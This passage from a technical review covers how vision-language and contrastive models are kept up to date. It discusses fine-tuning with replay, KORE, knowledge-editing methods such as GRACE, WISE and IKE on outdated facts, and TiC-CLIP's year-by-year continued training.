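Here θ_i is a weight, F_i estimates how much the old abilities depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Learning without forgetting (LwF) instead penalises changes in the model's outputs. Neither method needs old training data, which is attractive to someone who has only the released weights. Both kept most of the new facts (15.49% and 14.58%) but barely reduced the damage to old abilities, with average losses of 23.0% and 23.2%. Someone without the original data would probably do better to collect a few hundred ordinary questions and answers for replay.

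Jiang and colleagues split the new items into 4, 8 or 12 groups and trained the model on one group at a time. Each round interfered with what the model had learned in earlier rounds, and more rounds gave worse results. It is therefore better to save up new items and train on them together than to fine-tune every week.

### Rewording facts and adding photographs

Training on more versions of a fact helps only if they add information. Jiang and colleagues compared mechanical changes, such as swapping in a synonym or rotating a picture, with changes that require knowing the subject, such as rewriting the description or adding another real photograph of the same thing. The table gives the relative change in each score, with one added version per item for the second kind. The image experiments used only the entities.

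| Change to the training data | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms swapped in the text | −5.7% | −7.8% |
| Text rewritten | +11.3% | +39.8% |
| Picture rotated | −47.4% | −12.8% |
| New photograph added | +43.3% | +13.2% |

A second photograph of an SU7 might show it from the back or in another colour, which helps the model learn what all SU7s have in common. A rotated copy shows the same side of the same car and may encourage the model to memorise that one picture. Similarly, rewriting a description puts the maker's name in different places, so the model doesn't learn the name only as the next words in one particular sentence. Adding more rewritten versions continued to help.

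KORE takes this further. For each item, GPT-4o turns the summary into a conversation of up to ten exchanges, and software adds a recognition question, a captioning task and short questions with new pictures. The method also restricts where LoRA can change the model. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where A and B are small. If the columns of X are the inputs that a layer receives for old examples, then

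$$AX=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad(W_0+BA)X=W_0X$$

so the layer's output on those examples stays the same whatever B is. KORE estimates from 256 examples which directions the old inputs use least, builds A from those directions, freezes it and trains only B. The protection is approximate, because old inputs usually make some use of every direction.

With the same number of added parameters as LoRA, KORE doubled LLaVA-1.5's exact match on the new facts, from 15.23% to 30.65%. KORE's average score on the 12 older tests was 40.0, compared with 46.7 for the untouched model, 33.5 for LoRA and 43.0 for LoRA with replay. Its instruction-following score was still poor, at 38.5 against 62.3 with replay.

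Some of KORE's gain on new facts may come from similarities between its training data and the test. The same model wrote KORE's short training questions and the MMEVOKE questions from the same summaries, and both sets of pictures come from the same kind of Google search. Some training questions or photographs could therefore be nearly identical to those in the test. A fairer test would use questions that people wrote and photographs they took themselves. Even with this possible advantage, KORE scored 10 points below the best retrieval method.

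### Outdated facts in pictures and text

An operator who needs to correct one fact may not want to fine-tune. *V-DyKnow* (Mousavi, Moiola and colleagues, 2026) tests alternatives on 139 facts that change, such as the head of a government or an athlete's club. Of these, 82 are about 47 countries, 28 are about athletes and 29 are about 22 organisations. Each question has two forms, one with the subject's name and one with a flag, coat of arms, portrait or logo.

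The correct answers come from Wikidata, a public database that records when each fact was true. An answer is correct if it was true as of November 2025, outdated if it was true only before then, and irrelevant otherwise. Mousavi and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and counted the best answer, so the scores, given as percentages, are somewhat generous.

| Model | Picture: correct | Picture: outdated | Picture: irrelevant | Text: correct | Text: outdated | Text: irrelevant |
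|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 13 | 31 | 56 | 33 | 49 | 18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 22 | 36 | 42 | 31 | 45 | 24 |
| Molmo | 24 | 20 | 56 | 34 | 44 | 22 |
| Qwen2-VL | 28 | 38 | 34 | 36 | 44 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 | 38 | 30 | 39 | 40 | 22 |
| InternVL3.5 | 26 | 21 | 53 | 40 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71 | 18 | 11 | 72 | 19 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 15 | 10 | 76 | 14 | 9 |

A ninth model, PaliGemma 2, replied "unanswerable" to most questions.

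For most models, pictures produce fewer outdated answers than text does but more irrelevant ones, presumably because a model that mistakes one flag for another names the wrong country's leader. Among answers that were true at some time, though, the outdated share is higher for pictures than for text in six of the eight models in the table, usually by only a few percentage points. For the two OpenAI models, the difference between pictures and text has almost disappeared.

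Training data explains only some of the outdated answers. Molmo's developers published its training data, so Mousavi and colleagues could check the Wikipedia pages in it for ten facts on which the model's answers were outdated. In seven cases, the page didn't contain the current answer. In the other three, the page gave the current answer more often than any older one, but the model still gave an outdated answer.

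### Why edits often fail

Mousavi and colleagues then tried to correct the outdated answers of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. Two of the methods they used work inside the model. GRACE stores the internal activation that a question produces, together with the corrected output, and uses the correction whenever a later question produces a similar activation. WISE keeps edited knowledge in a second memory and selects which memory to use for each question. The score is the harmonic mean of success on the original question and success on a reworded one, so it is close to zero if either is.

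| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| WISE | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| GRACE | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Retrieved document | 73.5% | 80.1% |
| Correct document supplied | 84.4% | 92.8% |
| New fact and examples in the prompt (IKE) | 95.6% | 100.0% |

GRACE did better when people judged the answers, with 34% of Qwen2-VL's marked correct. If that figure refers to the original questions, a harmonic mean of 2.4% implies that only about 1% of answers to reworded ones were correct. The stored correction was probably tied too closely to one wording. IKE scores highest because its prompt already contains the right answer, which doesn't change what the model has learned.

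Editing also works less well as edits accumulate. Jiang and colleagues tested five methods on MMEVOKE with 10 to 4,000 edits. LTE scored highest at 10 edits, but its score fell from 62.48 to 32.88 at 4,000. LiveEdit, which adds small expert modules, fell only from 41.77 to 36.97 and scored highest at 4,000.

A correction made in text may also fail to carry over to questions about pictures. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that current methods don't update knowledge consistently across text and images, but their table has only one score per method, which doesn't show how often an edit transfers. They cite a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues that found that edits fail to transfer.

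*MC-MKE* (2024) separates the link between a picture and a name from the facts attached to the name. To answer "Which company makes this car?", an assistant must link the photograph to "SU7" and "SU7" to "Xiaomi". The first link would need an edit if Xiaomi renamed the car, and the second would need one if Xiaomi sold its car business. For a car that is new to the assistant, both links are missing, so editing the fact alone won't help someone who asks with a photograph.

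After any edit, an operator should therefore ask about the fact by name, in a paraphrase, with the original picture, and with a different picture. A few questions about similar things will show whether the edit has wrongly changed those answers too. For models that also generate images, *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) edits facts about 2,971 subjects in text, then requests a picture with a prompt that doesn't reveal the new answer. A second version of the test has the model state the relevant fact in words first, to see whether that improves the picture.

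### Ten years of captions for a contrastive model

Editing and fine-tuning suit a known list of new concepts. When content across the whole web has changed, a developer needs to train on a large sample of newer material. TiC-CLIP, by Garg and colleagues, is the founding study of how to do this for contrastive models. Its largest dataset has 12.7 billion image-text pairs from 2014 to 2022. Each pair's date is the month when a web crawl first recorded it, which can be later than the upload date. The two dates generally agreed in a check of 10,000 Flickr pictures.

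Garg and colleagues first checked whether OpenAI's CLIP, trained on data up to 2020, had become outdated. In their main test, the model must pick the right caption for a picture from thousands of candidates, or the right picture for a caption. On pairs from 2021 and 2022, CLIP scored about 8% lower than newer models from the OpenCLIP project. The gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19 and small for pictures from Flickr.

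The web crawls used to train some of the newer models could have included the test pairs, so Garg and colleagues trained replacements without those pairs and found the same pattern.

CLIP lost only about 1% overall on newer pictures of ImageNet's categories, so a test on those categories would have missed most of the problem. For motor vehicles, the loss was about 4% according to the main text and 7% according to the appendix. A team checking whether its model is out of date should test the categories it cares about, because an average over dogs, fruit and furniture can hide a large change in cars.

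### Training year against test year

To compare ways of updating, Garg and colleagues train a model up to each year and test it on every year. The results form a matrix. Here is a small example with invented numbers:

| Trained up to | Test on 2020 | Test on 2021 | Test on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 60 | 52 | 47 |
| 2021 | 57 | 61 | 53 |
| 2022 | 54 | 58 | 62 |

The diagonal entries measure each model on its own year and average 61. The three entries below the diagonal measure performance on earlier years (backward transfer) and average 56.3. The three above it measure performance on later years (forward transfer) and average 50.7.

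The averages can mislead if some years' tests are easier than others. Forgetting is easier to see down a column. On the 2020 test, the score falls from 60 to 54 as the model trains on later data. The top row shows how the 2020 model's score falls on later tests, although some of that fall could be because those tests are harder.

### Continuing instead of starting again

Garg and colleagues combined the earliest years into one step, leaving seven steps from 2016 to 2022. They compared retraining from scratch at every step with continuing from the latest model, with or without old data. The table shows results for the middle of their three dataset sizes, with compute given relative to the standard budget.

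| Method | Compute | ImageNet | Earlier years | Same year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, new data only | 1 | 44.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
| Continue, equal amounts of old and new data | 1 | 47.7 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
| Continue, all old data | 1 | 48.9 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
| Continue, all old data, longer training | 1.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
| Retrain at every step | 4 | 53.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

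Without replay, the model does well on the current year but loses about 10 points on earlier ones. Keeping only as much old data as new recovers most of that loss. With all the old data and 50% more compute, continued training nearly matches retraining while using about 2.7 times less compute. EWC didn't help here either, doing slightly worse in a smaller experiment than continued training with no protection against forgetting.

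The saving comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose each step brings the same amount of data and training on one step's worth costs C. Retraining at step t costs tC, so over T steps

$$\frac{\text{cost of retraining}}{\text{cost of continuing}}=\frac{C(1+2+\dots+T)}{TC}=\frac{T+1}{2}$$

This ratio is 4 for seven steps, and the longer training lowers it to 2.7. A team that needs only one model at the end saves nothing, because a single retraining on seven years of data also takes 7C. A team that already has a model and wants to add an eighth year would need 1.5C to continue training, compared with 8C to start again.

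All five methods score about the same on later years, between 41.1 and 41.8, so better training on old data doesn't prepare a model for concepts that appear afterward.

Training normally begins with a warm-up, during which the step size rises gradually from zero. Skipping the warm-up after the first year raised same-year retrieval from 53.0% to 57.3%. Lowering the maximum step size in later years, as people often do when fine-tuning, made the results worse.

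Filtering the training data can also favour older material. Developers often use an existing CLIP model to discard image-caption pairs that don't seem to match. If the model predates a new car, it may give a correctly captioned photograph of that car a low score, so the filter may discard the pairs that the update needs.

Because of the log-linear trend, a model will still learn little about obscure new things from a year of web data, so these need deliberate fine-tuning or retrieval even after the update.

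### Continued training in newer assistants

Later developers have made this kind of training a routine stage in building assistants. *Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker* (2025) describes a first stage with 50% text, 30% multimodal data and 20% data replayed from an earlier stage. *InternVideo3* (2026) used 16 million samples, or about 13.5 billion tokens, after changing the model's attention layers. The samples were 55% image-text pairs, 30% text and 15% captioned video.

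The main difference from TiC-CLIP is the large share of plain text. An assistant can lose its reasoning, coding and conversation abilities, and training on captions alone would do little to preserve them. Apriel's developers also trained the image encoder in this stage, which matters for new concepts that the encoder can't yet tell apart from older ones.

However, these projects did not aim to add recent knowledge. Apriel's developers wanted better reasoning and image understanding, and InternVideo3's developers wanted to restore general abilities after changing its design. *MLLM-CL* (2025) tests learning new subject areas separately from learning new abilities, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Current assistants still have no equivalent of TiC-CLIP's year-by-year matrix.

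The right amount of replay is also unsettled. Old examples made up about 9% of the training mixture in the MMEVOKE experiment, 20% in Apriel's first stage, and at least half in TiC-CLIP's replay runs after the first step. An operator can start with 10% old examples, run the old tests after a short trial, and add more if instruction following or conversation has worsened.
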